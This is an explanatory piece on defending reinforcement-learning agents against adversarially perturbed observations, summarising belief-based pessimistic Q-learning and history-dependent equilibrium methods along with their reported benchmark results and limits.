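A run of altered readings can rule out states that the latest reading alone would allow. Suppose the attacker can change each reading by at most 5 cm and the cart can move at most 2 cm between readings. A reading of 2.00 m puts the cart between 1.95 and 2.05 m, so at the next step it must be between 1.93 and 2.07 m. If the next reading is 2.09 m, the cart must also be between 2.04 and 2.14 m. Only 2.04 to 2.07 m satisfies both, so the range shrinks from 10 cm to 3 cm. An attacker can prevent this narrowing by making the false readings look like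 plausible motion. If every reading is 2.00 m, the range stays at 1.95 to 2.05 m.

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use this idea in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agent keeps a set of possible true states, called its belief, and chooses the action whose worst outcome over that set is best. The attacker knows the agent's policy and the true state, and can alter every observation up to a limit. The method requires access to the true states during training and at least an approximate value for the limit. If an attacker exceeds the limit, the belief may exclude the true state.

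In a simulated world where agents look for gold and avoid a bomb, an agent that used history and planned for the worst case earned an average reward of 176 under a PGD attack with a large budget. An ordinary agent scored −53, one that planned for the worst case but ignored history scored −71, and one that used history without planning for the worst case scored 46. These averages come from only ten episodes each, and the last two agents' scores varied widely, but the gap is large enough to suggest that using history and planning for the worst case work best together.

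Computing the exact set of possible states is impractical in large or continuous environments, so the tested agent used a recurrent network to generate a sample of likely states, which may not include the true one. Sun and Zheng trained the network on randomly chosen attacks, and they leave open how well it would resist an attacker who deliberately manipulates the agent's belief about the state.

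Memory can also help the attacker. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which both sides can use everything they have seen so far. The attacker knows the true state and may report any state from a permitted set around it. The researchers look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. They prove that in some games no strategy is best for every starting state, even with unlimited memory, so a defender needs to know how likely each starting state is. Given those probabilities, their algorithm finds strategies within a chosen tolerance of an equilibrium.

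In a small game solved by hand, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's expected reward from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker learned to choose its false report based on the agent's earlier action. But in a short version of the Atari game Freeway, giving both sides memory raised the agent's expected reward from 0.759 to 0.817. The expected reward without an attack was 0.857, so memory recovered about 60% of the loss.

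The Freeway test covered only 12 decisions and two similar-looking starting screens. Kaplowitz and colleagues found that in randomly generated games, every two extra decisions multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30. At that rate, computing an exact solution for a one-second inertial window of 200 readings is infeasible, so a practical defence would need approximations without the same guarantee.
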